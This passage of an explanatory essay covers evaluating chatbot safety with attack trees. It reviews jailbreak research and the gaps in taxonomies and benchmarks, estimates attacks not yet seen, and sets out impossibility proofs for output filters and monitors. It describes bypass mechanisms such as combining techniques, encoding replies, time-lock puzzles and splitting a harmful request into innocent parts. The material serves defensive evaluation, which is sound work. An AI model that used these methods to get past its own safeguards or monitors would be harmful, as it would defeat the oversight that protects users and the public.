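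Failed attempts also belong in the record, with a note of whether the model answered. The tree search succeeded in 8.5% of all attempts on Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Fable 5, but Fable 5 gave no reply to many of the prompts. Among attempts that got an answer, the rates were 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5. On a tree, the evaluator can use the overall rates to show how often the attack reaches its goal. The similar rates among answered attempts suggest that the difference between the models comes mostly from how often each declines to engage.

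Franco's records still have a gap. A quick automatic scorer selected the replies that the five judges saw, so the judges could remove false successes but could not recover harmful replies that the scorer had missed.

The record of an exercise with human testers should describe the testers and their instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts earlier exercises by the testers' expertise, their number (from fewer than a hundred to more than a thousand), and whether they worked alone or in teams. Findings from security experts may be a poor guide to what a casual user would try. Public competitions can supply thousands of attacks by people who have never seen the tree, but an evaluator can use them as findings only if the organisers recorded which ones succeeded.

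### A check on 932 papers

The largest exercise of this kind uses published research in place of a company's own findings. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, all of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 932 papers on attacks against language models from a public database. They had a language model extract every attack that could be carried out on a finished model. This produced 6,366 mentions, which they merged into 2,521 distinct attacks.

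Merging was difficult because researchers use many names for the same technique. One well-known method, which automatically searches for a string of characters that defeats a model's refusal, appeared under 29 names in 376 papers. An evaluator who counts names would greatly overestimate the number of techniques.

The researchers arranged the attacks in a taxonomy with 507 leaves. Of these, 401 match at least one attack from the papers they collected. They added the other 106, such as an instruction hidden in a calendar invitation, from their own reasoning about threats or from security literature outside the collection. An attack tree needs such leaves too, because a defender wants to test plausible attacks before anyone reports them. Each of these leaves should be marked "not tried" until someone tries the attack.

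Of the 2,521 attacks, 2,360 (93.6%) fit a leaf. The researchers reviewed the remaining 161 and dropped them as out of scope or not really attacks. The 93.6% is more like the 97% in the hardware shop's case than the 82%, because some leaves are so broad that they work much like "other", despite their specific names. Sixty leaves each contain ten or more distinct techniques, and the largest, for altered images, contains 126.

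To measure how consistently people can place attacks, two experts separately classified 115 of them. They chose the same leaf for 70.4%. The usual measure of such agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. With 507 leaves, two people would rarely agree by chance, so kappa (0.70) was almost the same as the percentage agreement. For 24 broader groups, agreement was 86.1% and kappa was 0.84. In 29 of the 34 disagreements about leaves, one expert had accepted the language model's choice while the other wanted a more specific leaf nearby. A written rule, such as "use the most specific leaf that fits", might have prevented many of these. Hiding the model's choice from both experts would also be better, since seeing it could pull them towards the same answer.

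Disagreement over which of two specific leaves an attack belongs to doesn't change the coverage figure, because the attack counts as covered either way, but it does change the number of findings in each leaf. An evaluator can therefore trust the totals for whole branches more than those for single leaves.

Iyer and colleagues also estimate how often new attacks appear. In about 18% of the mentions, the paper presented the attack as its own. This share fell from 27% in late 2023 to 15% in late 2024, then rose to 20% in the first half of 2026. They call this an apparent rate because a manual check showed that the extraction had missed 9 of 85 attacks, and all 9 were less well known.

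They interpret the percentage to mean that about a fifth of newly reported attacks extend the taxonomy, which seems too strong. A paper can announce a new attack that fits an existing leaf, as 40 of the 126 image attacks did. The percentage also depends on whether one counts mentions or distinct attacks, because famous attacks appear in hundreds of papers and increase the number of mentions. Of the 2,521 distinct attacks, 1,133 (45%) were new according to the papers that introduced them.

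### What the benchmarks cover

Iyer and colleagues then sorted the leaves into a grid of 24 cells. Its four rows are what the attacker is after: harmful output, control of the model's tools, private information, or disruption of the service. Its six columns are the defences that the attack gets around. They compared this grid with three main benchmarks, which together cover at most 6 of the 24 cells:

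| Benchmark | What it tests | Cells covered |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harmful output, by 18 attack methods | 4, two of them only partly |
| InjecAgent | Instructions hidden in material that an agent processes | 2 |
| AgentDojo | The same, in simulated workplaces | The same 2 as InjecAgent |

Three more benchmarks covered no new cells. The six covered cells are a quarter of the cells in the taxonomy but contain about 80% of its leaves. Iyer and colleagues prefer to measure coverage by cells, since a cell may have few leaves only because researchers have neglected it.

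Neither number quite suits an evaluator of safety behaviour. Most of the empty cells concern stolen information, hijacked tools or a disrupted service, which would belong in trees with different roots. In the row for harmful output, HarmBench covers four of six cells, and these contain 364 of the row's 377 leaves. But a cell counts as covered if the benchmark tests anything in it. HarmBench's 18 methods cannot test all 364 leaves, so most of them may still be untried.

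### Testing a scheme on its own sources

Iyer and colleagues chose the grid's rows and columns to fit every attack in their collection, so the high share of attacks that matched a leaf is partly a result of that choice. An evaluator who draws a tree from last year's red-team reports and then checks it against those reports has the same problem.

They also checked the taxonomy against an independent survey that cited 26 relevant papers, only 8 of which were in their collection. The taxonomy already had a place for every technique in the other 18. This is better evidence than the 93.6%, but 18 papers are few. Even if they were a random sample, finding no gaps would be compatible with about 15% of such papers describing something the taxonomy lacks. The taxonomy had also picked up these techniques from other papers that cite the 18, so the check provides little evidence about attacks that no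 researcher has published.

The taxonomy does less well on another outside check, the benchmarks, which exposed a problem that sorting the original papers did not. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test whether hidden instructions can make an agent reveal private information, but the corresponding cell of the grid has no leaves. Iyer and colleagues describe this as a gap in the literature they collected. Similar attacks may well be in the neighbouring cell for hijacked tools, since a model often has to use a tool to send the information out.

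Published research as a whole may also differ from what attackers do, as PIAtlas found when it compared benchmarks with a live competition. A company can therefore best test its tree against findings from people who attacked the product it runs and had no part in building the tree.

### Estimating what is still unseen

Even a good set of findings leaves out attacks that nobody has tried. Statisticians can estimate how common these attacks are using a method they developed for counting animal species and words. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recounts how Fisher, Corbet and Williams used the numbers of rarely seen species to estimate how many they had missed. Other statisticians later applied the idea to Shakespeare's vocabulary and estimated that he knew at least 35,000 words he never used.

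The simplest version is the Good-Turing estimate. As *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines it, one divides the number of items seen exactly once by the size of the sample. Suppose 14 techniques occur only once among the hardware shop's 200 findings. The estimated chance that the next finding uses a new technique is then

14 / 200 = 7%

If any one of the 200 findings had arrived last, it would have been new only if no other finding used the same technique. This is true of 14 of them, so the next finding should be new about 7% of the time. The estimate is rough because 14 is a small number.

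Unlike coverage, this estimate applies to the tree after the evaluator has added a leaf for every technique in the sample. The frozen tree had no specific leaf for 24 of the 200 findings, so it would miss about 12% of similar findings. The revised tree should miss at most about 7%. The real figure may be lower, because the tree also contains leaves that came from reasoning. If 5 of the 14 rare techniques already had leaves before the findings arrived, only 9 were new to the tree, and the estimate falls to 4.5%.

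The result depends on how finely the evaluator separates techniques. Broad leaves group different techniques together, so fewer occur only once and the tree looks more complete. Treating every new name as a new technique makes it look less complete.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to fuzzers, programs that test other software for faults by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. Each distinct behaviour that an input triggers is a "species", and the chance of discovering another measures the risk that remains after testing. The paper offers one model for inputs that belong to exactly one species and another for inputs that can belong to several. The 12 findings that fit two leaves would call for the second model, but the paper's experiments tested only the first. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to cases that a machine-learning system has encountered too rarely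 to handle reliably. The evaluator could similarly list techniques seen only once or twice as parts of the tree supported by little evidence.

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that every finding is an independent draw from the same fixed population, but attackers change techniques when one stops working. Suppose 120 of the 200 findings use a single technique and the developer blocks it. If everything else stays the same, future findings will resemble the remaining 80, of which 14 use a technique seen only once. The estimated chance that the next finding uses a new technique rises from 7% to 17.5%. It could go higher, because the attackers who relied on the blocked technique now have a reason to invent another. A popular prompt on a website can lower the chance, since hundreds of people will copy the prompt and produce nothing new.

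The estimate can be reasonably accurate even when testing adapts to earlier results. Böhme found this by running a fuzzer that uses earlier results to choose its next inputs on six programs for a total of 8.2 months. But the programs stayed the same throughout, whereas a chatbot's developer repairs weaknesses as testers report them. His estimates also cover only what that fuzzer could eventually find. Similarly, the 7% applies to more findings from similar testers, and a team with different skills could find something new much more often.

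The evaluator can test the assumption by writing down the estimate before the next batch of findings arrives. If the estimate was 7% and 20 of the next 100 findings use new techniques, the chatbot or the attackers have probably changed, and the evaluator should start a new count.

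## What free-form language does to the method

In Schneier's attack tree for a safe, cutting the safe open is a single action that either works or doesn't, and someone who has tried it on one safe knows roughly what will happen with another of the same make. In an attack tree for a chatbot, a leaf such as "claim a professional need for the information" is the set of all messages in which a user makes such a claim, in any language and about any profession. The chatbot may refuse most of these messages and answer a few.

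### How many texts a leaf contains

The huge number of possible messages, which rules out a complete model of a chatbot, also limits what a leaf can be. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model processes), a message of 50 tokens, or about two sentences, can take

100,000⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰

forms. Most of these are gibberish, but ruling them out hardly helps. If only one form in 10²⁰⁰ made sense, 10⁵⁰ messages would remain. A computer that had tested a billion of them every second since the universe began would have finished about 4 × 10²⁶.

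The leaves of a chatbot tree have to be categories of text, and an attacker can use a category if a single text in it works. A tester can mark a leaf "possible" after one success, but even after thousands of failures, almost all of the texts in that category are still untried.

An attack can be worded in many ways, and texts that look alike to an evaluator can get opposite results. A thief can also start cutting a safe at endless points, but moving the saw a millimetre changes nothing, so the owner can learn about the rest from one attempt. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on FAR.AI's leaderboard, explains that the testers adapted published jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected developers to have patched the exact wordings in wide circulation. The underlying mechanism can still work in new wording, so an evaluator who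 tests a leaf only with its best-known example may mark the whole leaf as held when only that example fails.

### Several techniques in one message

An OR node with ten techniques below it describes ten attacks, one for each. But a user can put several techniques into the same message, as most of the attackers in PIAtlas's competition sample did. Ten techniques have

2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023

non-empty combinations, so the tree leaves out 1,013 of them. If the order of the techniques also matters, there are almost ten million possibilities.

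A missing combination matters only if it works where its parts fail, since otherwise the tree already shows a way in. Bugnot, Choio and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Jailbreaking*, looked for such cases by applying all 132 ordered pairs of twelve simple techniques to 520 harmful requests. A language model rewrote each request with one technique, then rewrote the result with the other. A pair counted as a success if both techniques were still recognisable in the final message and the pair worked more often than either technique alone. On the three older models they tested, only a small share of pairs succeeded, and the effects differed between models. Any improvement counted, however slight, so some of the successes may be due to chance.

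Most of the 1,013 missing combinations are therefore probably harmless, but the evaluator can't identify the others from separate leaves. Skilled attackers do find harmful combinations. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards, ranging from single mechanisms to combinations of several. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), annotators labelled most of the attack conversations with more than one technique.

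The number of combinations remains unmanageable even under realistic restrictions. Timm and colleagues worked with 67 techniques: 23 that carry the harmful request, 21 that strengthen the attack, 17 that change the form of the text or turn it into another medium, and 6 follow-up messages. They allowed at most one change of form per attack, because models often cannot interpret text that has gone through several, but this still left more than 10⁸ attacks.

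### When each message depends on the last reply

A sequential AND node lists steps in a fixed order, which suits an intruder who must unlock a door before opening it. But someone in a long conversation with a chatbot reads each reply before deciding what to write, so they follow a strategy, meaning a choice of next message for every possible reply. Even if an analyst sorts replies into only refusals and partial answers, ten replies can form 1,024 different sequences. A tree would need a separate branch wherever the user responds differently.

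Timm and colleagues separate static attacks, whose text is ready in advance, from dynamic ones, which use the target's responses to search for something that works. Their follow-up messages are static because the software sends the same text whatever the model replies, so a sequential AND node can represent them. They left out dynamic attacks, including UK AISI's automated Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because each one requires an expensive search, although they note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but that result covers only attacks that could be written beforehand.

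### A new model under the same tree

Retraining a language model changes the numbers it uses to calculate every reply, whereas replacing a safe's lock leaves the walls unchanged. Retraining to fix one leaf can therefore affect any other leaf that depends on the model.

FAR.AI's results for two versions of Grok show that the changes can be uneven. In the expert-guided tests, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, they found a similar or greater number in the newer version, and random search found more in total. An evaluator who retested only the biological branch would have reported an improvement.

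A full retest of the sixteen attacks in the hardware shop's tree, at 300 tries each, takes 4,800 conversations for every new version of the model. Resending last year's successful messages takes fewer conversations, but if they all fail, the developer may simply have trained the model on those texts. The evaluator therefore also needs new messages that use the same mechanisms.

### Harm that the user puts together

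A chatbot can contribute to harm without giving a forbidden answer. In leaf A4 of the hardware shop's tree, for example, a customer divides a request into harmless-looking parts. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) compares this kind of attack to a loophole in Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, in which several robots each do something that seems innocent and a person is poisoned as a result. A filter that checks one conversation at a time receives only one of the parts.

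This also makes the leaf hard to test. A judge who scores each reply separately will find no failures, even if the customer ends up with complete instructions. The judge has to see all the replies together and decide whether they give this customer anything new.

That decision depends on who supplies the plan for combining the pieces. As Glukhov and colleagues point out, a chatbot that writes out the alphabet has supplied the parts of every forbidden text, but a user who knew how to arrange them would already know the text. Someone with no training may need the plan more than the pieces. If the chatbot also supplies the plan, the reply containing it is the best place for a defence. If the user gets the plan elsewhere, the chatbot's provider can do little except refuse harmless questions or look for patterns across the user's account.

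### What the proofs establish

Some researchers have tried to prove that engineering cannot close all these gaps. Their results each depend on particular assumptions, though they are often cited as if they applied to every chatbot.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

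Here P₋ is an ill-behaved source, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the ill-behaved source's share before anyone writes a prompt. Safety training may make α tiny. But a prompt that is much more typical of the ill-behaved source increases that source's weight in the continuation. If each sentence of the prompt multiplies the odds in its favour by e^β on average, then some prompt of about

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

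sentences will make the whole model behave badly. More exactly, behaviour has a score from −1 to 1, and the prompt brings the model's average score to within ε of the upper limit assumed for the ill-behaved source.

If α is one in 500 million, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives (20.0 + 2.3 + 1.4) / 5, or about five sentences. Training that made α a thousand times smaller would add only about one and a half sentences. These values of α and β are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. Wolf and colleagues also prove that a system prompt doesn't remove the problem, although the attacker's prompt has to grow in proportion to the system prompt's length.

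In an experiment on Llama 2, a few sentences from a copy of the model that had been trained to behave badly were enough to make the original behave badly too. The default system prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

The theorem requires the two sources to remain distinguishable however long the text becomes, and the ill-behaved source to remain bad whatever the prompt. Nobody can extract such sources from a real model, so the experiment used separately trained substitutes. The score applies to the next sentence and measures traits such as agreeableness, so a model can be "misaligned" in this sense and still give instructions that do not work. On the hardware shop's tree, the result covers the branch where the model complies, but not filters outside the model or the accuracy of the answer.

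Glukhov and colleagues consider filters that judge text by its meaning. They start from Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s about properties of what programs do. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. It follows that no filter can block all harmful programs and pass all harmless ones. They acknowledge that the theorem assumes unlimited memory and so does not strictly apply to real computers, but add that detecting malicious software is still hard in practice.

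They then give an argument that works for replies of limited length. Suppose the chatbot can write its answer in any reversible code the user describes. For any harmless-looking reply, some code would turn a forbidden reply into that text. A filter that checks only the reply, without information about which codes the user knows, can't rule this out, so it would have to block every reply to be certain of blocking forbidden content.

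This is a strong reason not to rely on an output filter alone, and it gives leaf B3 ("It cannot interpret the form of the reply") a theoretical basis. But the user normally has to explain the code to the chatbot, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover a filter that examines the question and answer together. The chatbot also has to apply the code without mistakes. Because the attacker doesn't know the answer in advance, the code has to work for any answer, and the encoded replies will usually look encoded. A company could block replies its filter can't read, but this would also block some legitimate ones.

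*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, any filter that runs much faster than the model will fail to distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof hides a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, a kind of encryption that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of computation. The model has time to open the puzzle, but the filter doesn't. The paper also constructs a case in which even a filter slower than the model can't recognise harmful outputs.

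The proofs rest on widely accepted but unproven cryptographic assumptions. They establish that such models exist, but not that a commercial chatbot is one of them. Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have foreshadowed real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in programs on the Ethereum network. Their results also concern filters without full access to the model's internals. Timm and colleagues recommend adding filters that use the model's internal signals, and the proofs do not show that all of these must fail.

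*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that if a model can produce every finite text, a filter can block all forbidden texts and pass all permitted ones if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. The "only if" half holds because such a filter would itself be that algorithm. If no such algorithm exists, every filter misclassifies infinitely many texts.

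Amer and colleagues stress that this result sets no minimum for the average error. All the mistakes could be in texts longer than anyone will ever read. If replies have a maximum length, a perfect filter is possible in principle, because it could list every possible reply with a verdict beside each. For replies of 50 tokens, the list would have 10²⁵⁰ entries. The hardware shop can't use either result to estimate how often its own filter will fail.

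### Sampling within categories

Attackers reuse a fairly small number of constructions, and evaluators can take advantage of this. Timm and colleagues found that their expert relied on a few effective techniques and left out many that random search included. Random search and expert guidance also exposed the same weak points, with a correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across two models and five fields of harm. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, placing a request in a harmless-looking context was the most common technique used alone, and the only one that appeared in a successful attack on each of nine tasks.

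An evaluator can therefore learn a lot by testing varied examples from each category, with more tests where attacks are common or have worked before. The categories also make it easier to test a new model, because they remain useful after particular wordings have stopped working. However, a single red-teamer designed FAR.AI's expert attacks, partly from experience of what usually works, so the concentration on a few techniques may reflect that person's habits.

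Sampling finds common weaknesses much more reliably than rare ones. FAR.AI's random search tried 1,000 of more than 10⁸ possible attacks. If one attack in a hundred worked, the sample would almost certainly include several. If one in 100,000 worked, more than a thousand attacks would still work, but the sample would have only about a 1% chance of including any.

The judge's errors can also hide weaknesses. Timm and colleagues' automated judge missed 23.6% of the successes that people had identified. If it missed successes at that rate throughout, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on about 69%, below the 75% needed to count as universal.

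### Crossing techniques in a table

To find combinations that an OR node omits, the evaluator can put one kind of technique in the rows of a table and another in the columns. Suppose the hardware shop's engineers try each combination 100 times and count the successes:

| Form of the request | No reason given | Professional need | Fictional scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Translated | 1 | 14 | 2 |
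| Encoded | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A tree with separate leaves for translation and professional need would show success rates of 1% and 2%. If combining the two techniques only gave the attacker two independent chances, the combination would work about 3% of the time. The table shows that it works 14% of the time, so the engineers should add an AND node for it and investigate why it works.

The evaluator can take the row and column labels from a published catalogue. According to Jedrzejewski and colleagues, MITRE ATLAS had 14 tactics and 58 techniques in 2025, and only six of the techniques were specific to language models. But its tactics are stages of an attack, such as reconnaissance, and grouping techniques by stage does not show which ones work better together. To find that out, the evaluator has to choose suitable labels and run the tests.

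A table of pairs soon becomes large. FAR.AI's 67 techniques make 2,211 pairs, and trying each pair 100 times would take more than 220,000 messages. The table also misses attacks that need three techniques at once. Timm and colleagues used a measure that needs fewer messages. They assembled attacks at random, then subtracted the success rate of attacks without a given technique from the rate of those with it. This can give each leaf a value even when attackers rarely use its technique alone. However, a technique that is very effective with one partner can still average close to zero if it is useless with most others.

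### Following the state of a conversation

For long conversations, an evaluator can draw a state model, in which each node is a situation and each arrow is a possible change from one to another. Unlike a tree, it can contain loops, so it can show a user returning to an earlier situation and trying something else.

A simple model for the hardware shop might have three states: a new conversation, a conversation in which the chatbot has refused, and one in which it has answered. Suppose a request succeeds 5% of the time in a new conversation, but only 1% of the time after a refusal. A user who makes ten requests in one conversation has a

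1 − 0.95 × 0.99⁹

chance of at least one success, or about 13%. If the user starts a new conversation after every refusal, the chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A leaf labelled "ask ten times" would hide this difference.

The assumption that refusals help the defender has some theoretical support. Wolf and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a user in a conversation has to write enough to outweigh the model's own well-behaved replies. Other conversations help the attacker, as when safeguards weaken over many messages. An evaluator could add a state for conversations in which the chatbot has already given a partial answer.

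The states are still categories, however, so the system can respond differently to the same next message in two conversations that both contain a refusal, just as it can to two texts in one leaf. Adding states makes the state model more accurate but requires more tests, and a complete model would need a state for every possible conversation.

State models work better for agents that use tools. Amer and colleagues consider a monitor that checks each action before a program performs it, where the possible actions form a finite list, such as commands to a device. Such a monitor can enforce a rule perfectly if an algorithm can decide which sequences of actions break the rule. A rule against sending customer records to an outside address could qualify, provided the monitor can recognise the records and sees every message before it leaves. The hardware shop's chatbot only writes text, so its monitor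 would still have to judge what the text means.

### Testing without a guarantee

The impossibility proofs rule out using an attack tree to certify that no attack exists, but an evaluator can still use one to choose tests. A successful attack is informative even though a clean result proves little. FAR.AI says the same of its own minimum standard. A model that fails it lacks defences already in use elsewhere, and one that meets it may still be insecure. Glukhov and colleagues likewise recommend established security measures, such as limiting each user's access and monitoring use, because these can reduce harm even if no filter is perfect.

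Amer and colleagues recommend replacing an absolute rule with a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated attacker. The hardware shop could set a limit of one success in a thousand attempts by untrained customers using the techniques on its tree, instead of promising that its chatbot will never explain how to disable an alarm. To show with 95% confidence that the chatbot meets this limit, the shop's engineers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success, drawn from those techniques in the proportions they expect customers to use. They would have to repeat the test whenever the model changed, and the result would not cover customers who invented new techniques.
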